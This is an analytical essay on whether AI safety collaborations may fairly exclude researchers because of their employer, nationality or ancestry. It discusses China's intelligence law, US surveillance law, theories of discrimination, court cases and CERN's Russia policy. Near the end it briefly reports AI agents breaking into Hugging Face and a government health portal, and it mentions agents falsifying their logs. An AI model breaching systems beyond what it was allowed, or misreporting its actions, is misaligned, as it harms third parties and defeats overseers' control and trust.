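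This argument applies even to a researcher who is honest, cares deeply about AI safety and dislikes her government. Accepting it does not require accusing her of anything, so it appeals to people who do not want to treat every Chinese colleague as a spy. The third premise is fairly safe, because an employer can usually read its staff's files and tell them to report on their work. Most of the dispute is about the first two.

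### What the National Intelligence Law requires

China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law on 27 June 2017. Under its central duty, in Article 7, any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as translated by Tanner (2017) in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. Under Article 14, the intelligence agencies "may demand that concerned organs, organizations, or citizens provide needed support, assistance, and cooperation". People and organisations must also keep secret any intelligence work they know about. The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) provides for up to 15 days' detention, or criminal prosecution in serious cases, for obstructing intelligence work or leaking state secrets connected with it.

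It is unclear how far "organisation" extends. A draft from May 2017 named enterprises explicitly, but the final law does not. Tanner sees the change as a softening but doubts it helps companies much, because officials could still approach their staff as citizens. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national China centre, thinks the drafters chose the vaguer word to cover organisations of every kind. She also reads the law as covering a Chinese parent's foreign subsidiaries. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun took the opposite view in an opinion that Huawei submitted in 2018, concluding that the company's subsidiaries and employees outside China were beyond the law's territorial jurisdiction. The legal answer may not matter much for the French engineer at Huawei in Paris because, as Carlsson points out, the parent company can instruct its subsidiary to cooperate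 or replace the subsidiary's managers with Chinese citizens.

Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate, a website that publishes English versions of Chinese laws, reads Article 7 more narrowly. He thinks it is far from clear that the article was meant to make people actively help gather information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the law punishes only those who obstruct intelligence work. Daum also points to Article 11, which describes intelligence work as collecting information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security or interests. Ordering a company to obtain an American laboratory's test methods would go well beyond that description.

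The law does require the agencies to respect human rights and stay within their powers, and it lets anyone report abuses. But Tanner notes that it never defines obstruction or distinguishes it from failing to help. It gives nobody an express right to decline and has no procedure for suspending an improper demand.

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Cory (2026) accepts that Daum may be right about the law's text but thinks this matters little in practice. He argues that no independent court in China can stop the state from taking a company's data, and that no transparency rule would reveal that it had done so. Daum concedes that a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services. Carlsson says that the duty to help is older than the law and rests on power and custom. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law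 and the country’s future intelligence competitions* likewise describes the law as codifying existing practice, though with significant new principles.

If these writers are right, the first premise is true, and the main evidence for it is how much the state can do to a company that refuses, rather than Article 7. A company with its headquarters, staff and licences in China has a great deal to lose.

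By the same reasoning, American companies with offices in China are exposed. Carlsson reads the law as covering foreign companies' operations in China, but not their parent companies abroad. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws might compel Chinese nationals working in China for American companies to assist in intelligence work. An ownership test would admit a researcher at an American company's Beijing laboratory, even though the compulsion argument also gives a reason to keep sensitive material from her.

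### Party committees and military-civil fusion

The Chinese Communist Party can also exert influence from inside a company. Its constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, and the larger ones have committees. State bodies have also taken "special management shares", small stakes that can bring a board seat, in many companies that hold a lot of data. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *TikTok's Identity Crisis* (2025) describes links between the state and companies in the ByteDance group through shares, board representation and an internal party organisation. Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok a threat to US national security* (2024) concludes that ByteDance has "no practical means, legal or otherwise, to resist" party pressure.

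A party committee gives officials a way to make requests of a company without a formal order that its lawyers could examine. But having a committee is weak evidence that anyone has asked for a foreign partner's research, because much of these committees' work in private companies is political study and recruiting members.

China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to use civilian technology to strengthen the defence industry, which gives the state a motive to ask companies for their work. A company's work on language models could therefore, in theory, end up in a military system. The think tank Brookings found that the policy is carried out much less consistently than it is written, according to Science|Business' *US report urges democratic countries to clamp down on AI research links* (2023). The Brookings researchers wrote that the party and state lack the "expertise, resources,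 or desire" to look into the operational details of every institution. This finding is more credible because the same report called for tighter restrictions. It recommended that institutions at least review partnerships with seven universities close to the Chinese military, and suggested that universities consider screening out "high risk" students such as party members.

Cory concedes that the public evidence cannot establish whether Beijing deliberately gathers data through Chinese companies' expansion abroad, but argues that the power to compel is "always on, regardless of whether it is being actively used". That power means the state could obtain what a Chinese partner holds, but does not indicate how likely it is to do so.

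How much that uncertainty matters depends on how much harm a leak would do. A developer cannot take back leaked model weights, so even a small chance of losing them is a good reason to refuse to share them. But if the partners are sharing only a draft about why chatbots flatter their users, they could tolerate the Chinese government reading it.

### American powers of compulsion

A researcher in Berlin or Beijing could make a similar argument against working with American companies. Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008 to let the government compel American communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court reviews the general procedures but does not approve each target. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers served with a valid warrant or similar order to produce data they control, even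 if they store it in another country. The government can often forbid a company to disclose a particular demand.

Cory answers that American processes are "visible and contestable". US cloud companies publish reports on the government requests they receive. Tanner adds that corporations and foundations have gone to court over National Security Letters, which are secret demands for records, and over their confidentiality clauses. These protections have limits. Yahoo was able to challenge surveillance orders in court under the law that preceded Section 702, but it lost in 2008, and the public did not learn for years that Yahoo was the company involved. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 but publicly disputed the government's reasons.

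Courts and publicity restrain the two states to different degrees, but both governments can compel companies to hand over information and can require secrecy. Foreigners also get less protection from the American safeguards, since Section 702 surveillance is aimed at them.

An American laboratory that singles out Chinese companies must therefore also assume that the Chinese government would use what it obtained against the laboratory or the United States. Many Americans would readily accept this, but it is a judgement about rivalry between two states, and the organisers of a conference in Switzerland or Brazil might not share it.

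### Which collaborations the compulsion argument covers

The argument matters only when a partner gives the company's researcher something that the Chinese state could not easily get elsewhere. Brookings similarly recommended checking whether a joint project gives Chinese collaborators resources, such as new engineering know-how or private datasets, that they could not get by reading the final paper.

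| Form of collaboration | What the state could get from the researcher's employer | Is compulsion a good reason to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Nothing it cannot already read | No |
| Peer review | A manuscript some months early | Rarely |
| Joint research | Unpublished code, know-how and failed attempts | Depends on the project |
| Shared evaluation | Test questions, and sometimes elicitation techniques | Only if the techniques or model access are sensitive |
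| Threat and vulnerability reports | A usable attack before the repair | Usually, until the repair |
| Unreleased models and weights | The model's abilities, or the model itself | Yes |

Vulnerability reports are the hardest case. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. So an American team that warns a Chinese company about a flaw may also be informing the Chinese state before anyone has fixed it, even if the state never secretly orders the company to share the warning. But if the flaw is in the Chinese company's own product, withholding the report would leave the product's users exposed, including those outside China.

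The compulsion argument also applies only to information that flows towards the company. A Huawei engineer who submits a paper or gives a talk is supplying information. The NeurIPS rule of March 2026 would have barred her submission. The compulsion argument does not support that, though it does give a reason to keep her away from an unreleased model.

The argument's first premise is false for the Chinese citizen at a US laboratory, because her employer is not under Chinese control. Some writers still apply the argument to her. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, calls cooperation with Chinese intelligence "a requirement for all Chinese everywhere". Carlsson also reads the law as covering citizens living abroad. But Beijing cannot order the laboratory to open its files, and the laboratory can limit what each employee sees. If Chinese intelligence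 approaches her, she can tell her employer or the American authorities with far less danger than a colleague in Shenzhen would face.

Officials could still put pressure on her personally, such as through her parents in China. Carlsson takes this risk seriously, but says citizenship matters less in practice, because the state can use family ties or property in China to pressure people with any passport. She adds that China's leaders also define who is Chinese by ancestry. A US citizen whose mother lives in Wuhan may therefore be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated. Finding out who is at risk would mean asking about each person's circumstances, and knowing their employer's country would not help.

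### The clear-rule argument

Supporters of exclusion by origin can also argue that judging researchers one at a time is too expensive, and sometimes impossible. Checking whether a partner's employer does military work requires asking about its contracts, funders and internal units. Carlsson explains that China's secrecy and counter-espionage laws deter such checks by punishing leaks of loosely defined information. The Chinese authorities have detained several foreign professionals since the counter-espionage law took effect. A small non-profit cannot run such an investigation, but it can look up where a company is headquartered.

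An ownership rule may also be harder to evade than an informal check, which a Chinese company's subsidiary could pass by appearing to be an independent start-up. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that Chinese companies are using a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore to get around controls and acquire US technology.

The existing rules are not very clear. NSF, for example, does not define "collaboration", and there are competing ways to count ownership. An intelligence service can also learn from a published rule which employers to avoid. It could recruit someone at an unlisted university or a European company, and that person would pass a test of company origin.

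A simple rule saves the organiser time, but the people it wrongly excludes bear much of the harm. Such a rule is easiest to defend when very few outsiders need access and one mistake could be disastrous, as with model weights. Peer review involves thousands of people and usually reveals little that won't later become public. An organiser therefore doesn't need to investigate most reviewers' employers, so avoiding that work is a weak reason to exclude anyone.

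### The one-way-benefit argument

Moolenaar said that NSF's policy "will protect taxpayer-funded research and innovation". One reason to protect such research is that collaboration may help one side more than the other. If an American team shares its unfinished code and methods while its Chinese partners share only finished papers, the Chinese side learns more.

Chinese law makes this a reasonable worry. According to NCSC, the revised counter-espionage law extends well beyond state secrets to any documents or data related to national security interests, so a Chinese researcher may not know what she can safely share. Carlsson expects Chinese companies in sensitive sectors to prefer Chinese partners to reduce the risk of leaks to foreigners.

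However, Chinese researchers contribute a great deal to shared research. For example, The Wire China reported that China had more papers than the United States at NeurIPS 2025. The Brookings researchers found that knowledge often flowed from American companies' laboratories in China back to the United States. Cory, who supports a tougher policy towards China, notes that the Chinese robotics companies AgiBot and Fourier have released open training datasets. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities said that some members of Congress still believe the United States has "a monopoly on knowledge". Smith represents universities with an interest in open collaboration, and Global Times, which repeated his remark, is a Chinese state newspaper. But the publication figures support his implied point that the United States has no such monopoly.

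These examples are weaker evidence about any particular project. An American can read a Tsinghua paper or download an open dataset without collaborating with anyone in China, so a large Chinese output does not prove that joint work is a fair exchange. Judging that would require comparing the unpublished code, data and know-how that each side contributes. The partners can agree at the start on what each will contribute, and stop if one side holds back. A Chinese team could make the same complaint about American companies that keep their best models' weights and training methods secret.

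### The complicity argument

Moolenaar's reference to human rights abusers raises a concern about complicity, which is separate from the concern about leaks. The Commerce Department listed SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek over their alleged role in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. A joint paper with one of these companies could help it recruit staff and present itself as a responsible developer, even if every result were public. The complicity argument therefore applies to open publications, where the compulsion argument is very weak.

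An objection to companies' involvement in surveillance or weapons doesn't apply to every company from a given country, because it depends on what each company has done. A Chinese company that makes tutoring software may have no part in either, while a French or American company may be deeply involved in both. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all accepted Pentagon contracts in 2025, so anyone who objects to Chinese companies' military ties has to explain why those contracts are different. They may have a good explanation based on what each military does with the technology, but then they are objecting to that use rather than to the company's origin.

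The case for exclusion also depends on what the research is about. Helping a surveillance company improve face recognition could contribute directly to repression, but helping it stop a language model from explaining how to make a biological weapon probably would not. The company might still use that partnership to improve its reputation.

How much standing a company gains also depends on the form of collaboration. A jointly branded safety laboratory would give Megvii a good deal of respectability, while an anonymous review of an employee's paper would give it almost none. A university that objects to Megvii's surveillance work could refuse joint branding and still let its professors review that paper.

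## The case that exclusion by origin is unfair discrimination

A Megvii engineer who offers to review papers may have had no say in the company's surveillance contracts and may never have passed anything to the Chinese state. Critics of exclusion by origin say that an organiser who turns her away penalises her for what other people did or might do. Supporters can reply that nobody has a right to a collaborator. That seems correct for two friends choosing a co-author, but it is less convincing for a large conference, a public funder or a company whose models many researchers study, because researchers cannot easily get what these offer elsewhere.

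Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, uses "group discrimination" for treating people differently because they belong to different "socially salient" groups, and argues that many instances of it are wrongful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, philosophers still disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, but on standard accounts a group is salient if it shapes how people deal with each other in important parts of social life, as race, religion and gender do. People of Chinese ancestry clearly form such a group, but the staff of one company probably do not. On these accounts, turning away a Huawei engineer because of her employer may not count as discrimination, even if it is unfair in some other way.

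### When the average is accurate

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 researchers at companies from a certain country would leak a partner's confidential work, compared with one in 10,000 elsewhere. If those companies employ 5,000 researchers and 50,000 work elsewhere, each group would produce about five leaks. Excluding the companies would prevent half the leaks, and the decision would be based on an accurate average, since their researchers are ten times as likely to leak. But it would also exclude about 4,995 people who would never have leaked anything.

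Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating a person by the average of a group because the group trait predicts something that matters. The harm to those 4,995 people grows as more organisations adopt the same rule, because each one excludes the same people. If laboratories judged applicants separately, they would make mistakes about different people.

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, defended generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that nobody can avoid it. A laboratory that studies an applicant's references and past conduct is still predicting her behaviour from what people with similar records have done. Individual assessment therefore also relies on categories, though finer ones. Schauer would judge a generalisation by whether it is statistically sound and whether a better test is worth the extra resources. But he thought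 there was good reason to avoid using race even where it predicts something, partly because people tend to give it more weight than the evidence supports.

Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) argues that drawing a distinction between people is wrong when it demeans some of them by treating them as having less moral worth than others. Whether the distinction is accurate is largely irrelevant. Whether it demeans depends on what it expresses in a particular society, given the group's history and standing. The motives of the person drawing the distinction and the feelings of the person subjected to it do not determine whether it does.

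Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013) that when discrimination is wrong, the reason is that it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been. In his view, harm to people who are already badly off counts for more.

Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) explains how a decision-maker can use statistics and still treat someone as an individual. The decision-maker must give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how the person has used her freedom to shape her own life, and must not treat her future choices as already determined by her group membership.

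None of the four wrote about AI researchers, but their accounts yield fairly definite verdicts on the four people in the opening example.

| Researcher and ground for exclusion | Schauer: is the generalisation sound? | Hellman: does it demean? | Lippert-Rasmussen: how much harm? | Eidelson: does it disregard her as an individual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen at a US laboratory, by nationality | Only with good evidence about people in her position | Probably, if the rule singles out Chinese citizens | Severe, since she may lose her job and then her visa | Yes, because the laboratory knows her record |
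| US citizen at a Chinese company's California office, by ownership | Yes, for sensitive material | No | Limited, if she can change jobs | No |
| French citizen at Huawei in Paris, by employer | Yes, for sensitive material | Probably not | Moderate, since many organisations exclude him at once | No, if the worry is what Huawei can be made to hand over |
| Chinese-born US citizen at a university, by ancestry | No | Yes | Serious, if many colleagues do the same | Yes |

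On all four accounts, excluding the Chinese-born US citizen is wrong, though for different reasons. Hellman would point out that Congress barred most Chinese immigration from 1882 to 1943 and that Americans have often doubted the loyalty of citizens with Asian ancestry. Given that history, excluding a citizen for being born in China repeats an old message about who counts as a real American.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions about the order of June 2026, which barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two best models. States often distinguish citizens from foreigners, as in elections, usually without demeaning anyone, and British and Canadian engineers lost access along with Chinese ones. An order against Chinese nationals alone would have harmed far fewer people but would have marked them out as untrustworthy. The broad order is therefore fairer on Hellman's account, while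 the narrow one is, other things being equal, fairer on Lippert-Rasmussen's. An official who wants to be fair has to decide whether it matters more to avoid demeaning people or to avoid harming them.

Eidelson's account conflicts most with the compulsion argument when the researcher works for an American company. A laboratory that has employed a Chinese citizen for five years already has plenty of evidence about her, and an order based on her passport makes it ignore that evidence. For the French engineer at Huawei, the compulsion argument rests on a prediction about what a state might do to his employer, not about his character. A spotless record would not change that prediction, so ignoring his record is not disrespectful to him. This defence holds only while the material is worth protecting.

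### The reply that people choose their employers

Supporters of employer rules often point out that people choose where they work but not where they are born. If a researcher takes a job at Huawei knowing that it will exclude her from certain collaborations, it seems odd for her to complain.

Whether people chose a trait does not by itself determine whether excluding them for it is unfair. It is wrong to refuse a convert a job even though people can choose their religion, and an airline may decline to hire a blind pilot even though nobody chooses to be blind. Choice matters here because it may give a researcher a reasonable way to avoid being excluded, though this varies a great deal from person to person.

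The American in California can probably find another job in the same city, and perhaps the French engineer can too, since several companies do AI research in Paris. Leaving Chinese companies is much harder for a researcher in Hangzhou, because they offer most of the good jobs near her, she would need a visa to work elsewhere, and she may need her own government's permission to leave. Some people never made the choice. An engineer who joined Huawei in 2015 did so before the US government listed the company, and a Chinese buyer may take over a British start-up after its staff have signed their contracts.

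Citizenship can be even harder to leave than a job. UKrant's *Knowledge embargo has a price* reports that Nasser Kalantar, a Dutch-Iranian physicist, cannot give up his Iranian nationality. A rule based on employer is therefore usually fairer in this respect than one based on nationality, provided that leaving the company restores access. It loses this advantage if laboratories permanently hold a former job at Huawei against someone, because she cannot change where she used to work.

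Critics also suspect that employer rules are a pretext for excluding Chinese people. Most employees of Chinese companies are Chinese, so even a rule that is really about ownership falls mainly on them. That effect alone does not prove that ancestry is the motive. A better test is to compare applicants who differ in one respect. An organiser is excluding people by ancestry if she rejects a Chinese engineer at Huawei in Paris but admits his French colleague, and by employer if she rejects both but admits a Chinese citizen from an American laboratory.

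Enforcement can depend on ancestry even when the rule itself passes that test. A programme committee that looks up employers only for authors with Chinese names will find Chinese employers but miss a French researcher at Huawei. Unless the committee checks every author's affiliation, which takes more work, it is choosing whom to investigate by ancestry and then judging them by employer.

The chosen-employer reply sometimes also means that anyone who takes a company's salary is responsible for what the company does. That may be fair for a director who approved a surveillance contract or an engineer who built the system. It is much harder to defend for a researcher who joined the same company to make its chatbot refuse dangerous requests, since she may be reducing the harm the company does. Her responsibility depends on her role, what she knew, and whether she could have objected. The compulsion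 argument does not depend on her guilt, so an organiser who relies on it should not add that she deserves to be excluded.

### American law: origin, citizenship and ancestry

American law divides these grounds among several statutes, each with gaps. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A laboratory of that size therefore may not refuse to hire someone because her family came from China.

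Title VII has a narrow national-security exception. An employer may refuse someone a post if a federal security programme under a statute or executive order sets a requirement for that post that the person has not met. The exception covers a laboratory that rejects an applicant for lacking a clearance the government demands, but not one that adopts its own rule against people of Chinese descent, even if it sincerely fears espionage.

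In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that "national origin" in Title VII does not include citizenship. Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in Texas, had applied for a job as a seamstress, and the company turned her down because it did not hire foreigners. People of Mexican ancestry made up more than 96 percent of the workforce at the division where she applied, so the company was plainly not avoiding them. The Court added that a citizenship rule is still unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin, as when an employer hires foreigners of Anglo-Saxon background but refuses those of Mexican or Spanish ancestry. By that reasoning, a laboratory that hires British and German citizens but no Chinese citizens is at greater legal risk under Title VII than one that hires only Americans.

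Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens. It applies to employers of any size and to contracts outside employment, so it could cover a consultancy agreement or a subscription to a model. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), an Iraqi-born American professor sued a college that had refused him tenure. The Supreme Court held that the statute covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, but not discrimination based only on the country someone comes from. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the statute also stops private parties from discriminating against non-citizens.

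The Immigration and Nationality Act (INA) fills part of the gap that *Espinoza* left. It forbids employers with at least four employees from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires them to. This protection covers US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. The INA also forbids discrimination by national origin at employers with four to 14 employees, which are too small for Title VII and include some research non-profits.

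The Justice Department applied the INA to export-control screening in its April 2023 settlement with General Motors. According to the Justice Department, General Motors required permanent residents to present an unexpired foreign passport before it would employ them, although the deemed-export rule does not cover them. It had also combined its export check with the check every American employer makes of a new worker's permission to work, and so demanded unnecessary documents from non-citizens. JURIST's *DOJ reaches $365,000 settlement with General Motors in discrimination dispute* (2023) reports that the department's formal finding concerned "unfair documentary practices". General Motors paid $365,000 and agreed to separate the two checks, but did not admit wrongdoing (van der Luit-Drummond, *General Motors settles DoJ claims of immigration-related bias*, 2023).

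After the settlement, employers could still ask whether a new engineer needs a licence. But according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary of the department's guidance, *DOJ Issues Guidance on Avoiding Immigration-Related Discrimination* (2023), employers cannot use export controls as a reason to limit jobs to people of certain citizenships or origins. An AI company that advertises a post for "US citizens only" because its models are sensitive would therefore need a specific legal requirement to justify the restriction.

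Together these laws protect the Chinese-born US citizen quite well from discrimination by employers. They protect the Chinese citizen at a US laboratory much less while she is on a temporary visa, although on Eidelson's account she has one of the clearest moral complaints. None of them protects the American in California from exclusion based on who owns her company, because the company's ownership is not her race, origin or citizenship. Title VII and the INA also do not normally apply when a conference rejects a paper, because the conference does not employ the author.

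Constitutional law applies when a public authority decides whom to exclude. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down a Puerto Rican law that kept most foreigners from practising as private civil engineers. But courts give the federal government much more room than states and territories to treat foreigners differently, so that ruling would be of limited use in challenging a measure like the June order.

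### The Iranian students in the Netherlands

Dutch courts have examined a security rule much closer to the present dispute. In December 2006, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1737 called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals that could contribute to Iran's nuclear programme or its means of delivering nuclear weapons. From July 2008, the Netherlands barred Iranian citizens from parts of certain master's degrees and from five nuclear sites, including the research reactors at Delft and Petten. For a time, the University of Twente refused all students from Iran, arguing that it could not keep them out of open lectures, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012).

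Three people with both Dutch and Iranian citizenship, none of them accused of passing anything to Iran, sued the state. Enserink (2010) named them in *Science* as Kalantar, a professor of nuclear physics at Groningen; Behnam Taebi, who was writing a doctorate on the philosophy of technology at Delft; and Kawe Bitaraf, a chemistry student there.

Human rights law lets a state treat people differently by nationality if it has an objective and reasonable justification. Courts usually ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure serves it, and whether the measure goes further than it needs to. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Iraanse studenten winnen rechtszaak tegen Staat* reports that on 3 February 2010 the District Court in The Hague found no such justification for the rule Iranian students had challenged, and declared it non-binding. The court held that the rule breached the ban on discrimination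 in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

The government appealed, but it also rewrote the rule. In the new version, *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2007* (2010), published in the official gazette, the Staatscourant, it dropped the ban on visiting nuclear sites and promised individual assessments. An Iranian could apply for an exemption, which the education minister would refuse only if he considered the risk unacceptably high, and could appeal against a refusal. The government insisted that the rule was aimed at particular Iranians who posed a risk, not at Iranians as a group. It also conceded that Iran would not necessarily benefit from the knowledge of people with dual nationality, such as refugees. Yet only Iranians had to apply, so an Iranian refugee had to show that she was harmless, while a German student with links to an Iranian arms buyer did not.

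In 2011 the Court of Appeal upheld the first ruling. According to *Gerechtshof*, a press release from the winning claimants, the court held that the United Nations had never asked states to exclude a whole population group and that the exclusion was not effective. The court said that if the state wanted to protect its secrets better, it should take precautions against everyone, whatever their nationality. It also found that the stigma reduced the claimants' chances of an academic post or a doctoral place. The government continued to apply the rule to other Iranians, arguing that the judgment covered only the people who had sued, according to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

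On 14 December 2012 the Supreme Court also ruled for the claimants. It held that the state could carry out the sanctions without distinguishing between Iranians and others. The state had argued that this was impossible, but other countries had managed it, and the court called the argument "unconvincing", DutchNews.nl reports. The state lost because it had not shown that it needed a nationality rule to keep nuclear knowledge from Iran, an obligation the court did not dispute.

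Busstra (2014), in *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference*, criticizes the judgment because the Supreme Court too readily followed two European courts in reviewing measures that the Security Council had required, without working out its own reasons. She worked at the Dutch foreign ministry, whose regulation the court had just ruled against. Her objection is more about how United Nations obligations rank against other law than about whether the rule was fair, but the state did have a serious argument here, since the resolution itself referred to Iranian nationals.

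The 2013 replacement rule suggests that the court was right about what was possible. *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (Staatscourant, 2013) requires people of every nationality, including Dutch people, to have a licence to study the listed subjects, and the minister must grant it unless the risk is unacceptably high. The government also narrowed the list to the most advanced fields. The 2010 list had included broad areas such as materials science and metalworking, each with a specified military or nuclear application, while the new one had six entries, all at Delft, including reactor physics, re-entry technology and a student rocket project. Officials had a stronger reason to keep the list short once Dutch students had to apply too.

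In March 2019 the foreign minister, Stef Blok, announced that the Netherlands would immediately start screening students and scientists from Iran in sensitive subjects, as Argos' *How to keep out foreign researchers?* recounts. Kalantar saw the announcement on television and was dumbfounded. The rulings also have little bearing on rules about employers. They would help a Chinese student whom a Dutch university refused because of her passport, but they do not settle whether the university could refuse someone because she works for Huawei.

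### CERN and the Russian institutes

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, had to decide whether to exclude researchers because of their employer. It announced that it would end all relations with Russian institutions on 30 November 2024 but continue relations with scientists of Russian nationality "otherwise affiliated with CERN" (CERN, 2023). A Russian physicist at a French university could therefore keep working with CERN, while a colleague doing the same analysis for a Moscow institute could not.

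People at Russian institutes had a long time to find another employer. Those who held CERN passes in the spring and summer of 2022 could stay until the end of November 2024, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). Colleagues helped them look for posts. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 found affiliations in Europe or the United States that let them stay. CERN gave priority to those it needed to run the accelerator and experiments, and to people who could not safely return to Russia, some of whom had signed statements against the government. Roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

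However, most people did not move. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the war, and in 2024 a spokesman put the number still facing the cut-off at just under 500, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. Several hundred of the original 1,000 belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, near Moscow, which kept its own agreement with CERN. So the policy did not exclude people for being Russian, but many physicists in Russia had no practical way to change employers.

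The exception for JINR shows that an institutional rule can depend on legal form. JINR is an international organisation with 16 member countries, so the agreement with Russia did not cover it. Yet nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its employees come from Russia. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works at CERN, told Physics Today that JINR collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes that are under sanctions for obtaining or trying to obtain supplies for the Russian military. Critics of the break wanted to keep JINR as a channel for talking to Russian scientists after the war. CERN compromised by continuing existing work with JINR but allowing no new joint projects or participants.

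CERN's motive also differed from the one behind most American restrictions. Its research is open, so it had little reason to fear leaks, and its council cited the invasion as the reason for its decision. Supporters argued that Russian institutes had endorsed the war. This complicity argument applies better to an institution than to each of its staff, particularly those who had publicly opposed the war. CERN partly recognised this difference by helping people to leave.

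CERN's distinction fits the wording of the main international statement on the subject, a principle of the International Science Council, which is a federation of scientific academies and disciplinary unions. The council holds that science requires freedom of movement, association, expression and communication for scientists. It opposes discrimination on such grounds as ethnic origin, citizenship and political opinion. The list does not mention a scientist's employer, but the words "such factors as" show that it is not exhaustive. The council also asks scientists to recognise the possible harms of their work, so the principle does not rule out every security restriction. The council asks its members to commit to the principle, but a researcher cannot sue a conference for breaching it.

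### Conditions for a fair exclusion

Most critics think some exclusions are fair. The Dutch courts left the state free to keep nuclear knowledge from Iran, and the claimants' lawyer did not need to argue that reactor designs should be public. Their reasoning, and that of most of the philosophers, would allow an exclusion that meets four conditions.

The organisation has to state what risk it fears, from whom, and involving which material. A foreign engineer at Anthropic could not have answered the June order because, by the company's account, the letter gave no details. A clear statement also shows when the rule does not match the reason, as when a conference that says it fears leaks turns away papers.

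Exclusion also needs evidence that the ground for it raises the particular risk in question. China's power over companies on its territory, for instance, is not evidence that a professor in Ohio whose parents came from Shanghai poses a risk. Programmes such as the China Initiative drew much of their criticism because investigators seemed to treat the Chinese government's power as a reason to suspect people of Chinese descent.

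The exclusion should also be the least restrictive measure that deals with the risk. The Dutch state lost its case on this condition. An AI laboratory worried about its elicitation techniques could withhold those techniques and still discuss test results with a Chinese company's researchers. Exclusion meets the condition if nothing less would protect the material, as may be true of model weights.

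Finally, the researcher should have a way to appeal. A company on the Entity List can ask the Commerce Department to remove it, but the rules give an engineer who works there no way to appeal for herself. She could use an appeal to show that the organisation has her employer's ownership wrong, that she has left the company, or that the material is already public. These grounds are relevant even under the compulsion argument, which does not claim that she has done anything wrong. If a government has secret evidence that it cannot show her, someone with clearance could review it on her behalf. A non-profit with six staff cannot run a tribunal, but it can give her its reason in writing and ask a colleague who did not make the decision to review it.

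## The case that AI safety needs researchers from rival countries' companies

An exclusion can meet all four of those conditions and still be a mistake if the researcher could have helped make her company's models safer. People who want rival countries' companies to take part in AI safety work worry less about the researcher than about everyone her company's models might harm, including people in the country that excluded her.

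### The shared-risk argument

1. Some of the harm that AI systems can do crosses borders.
2. Companies in several countries, including China, build systems capable of such harm.
3. A safety method protects people only from systems whose developers use it.
4. Companies adopt a method more readily when their own staff helped develop it.
5. Therefore, keeping those companies' researchers out of safety work leaves everyone less safe.

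Recent incidents support the first premise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australians had no control over how OpenAI trained or contained that agent. Americans would be in the same position if a Chinese company's agent broke into a hospital network in Ohio.

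The third premise follows from how developers build safeguards. Suppose a team in London finds a way to stop agents from falsifying their logs. If Anthropic uses it and Alibaba does not, people everywhere remain exposed to Alibaba's agents. The other two premises need more evidence.

### How far Chinese models trail the leaders

In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged by about three months, but that estimate included American models such as Meta's Llama. Both figures come from an index of many benchmarks, and developers can tune their models to benchmarks, so the gap in practical use may be wider. The figures also predate most of the models released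 in 2026.

After the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said that the United States was still ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, VOA reports. The gap in chips may be much larger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If a shortage of chips slows Chinese developers, their models could fall further behind too.

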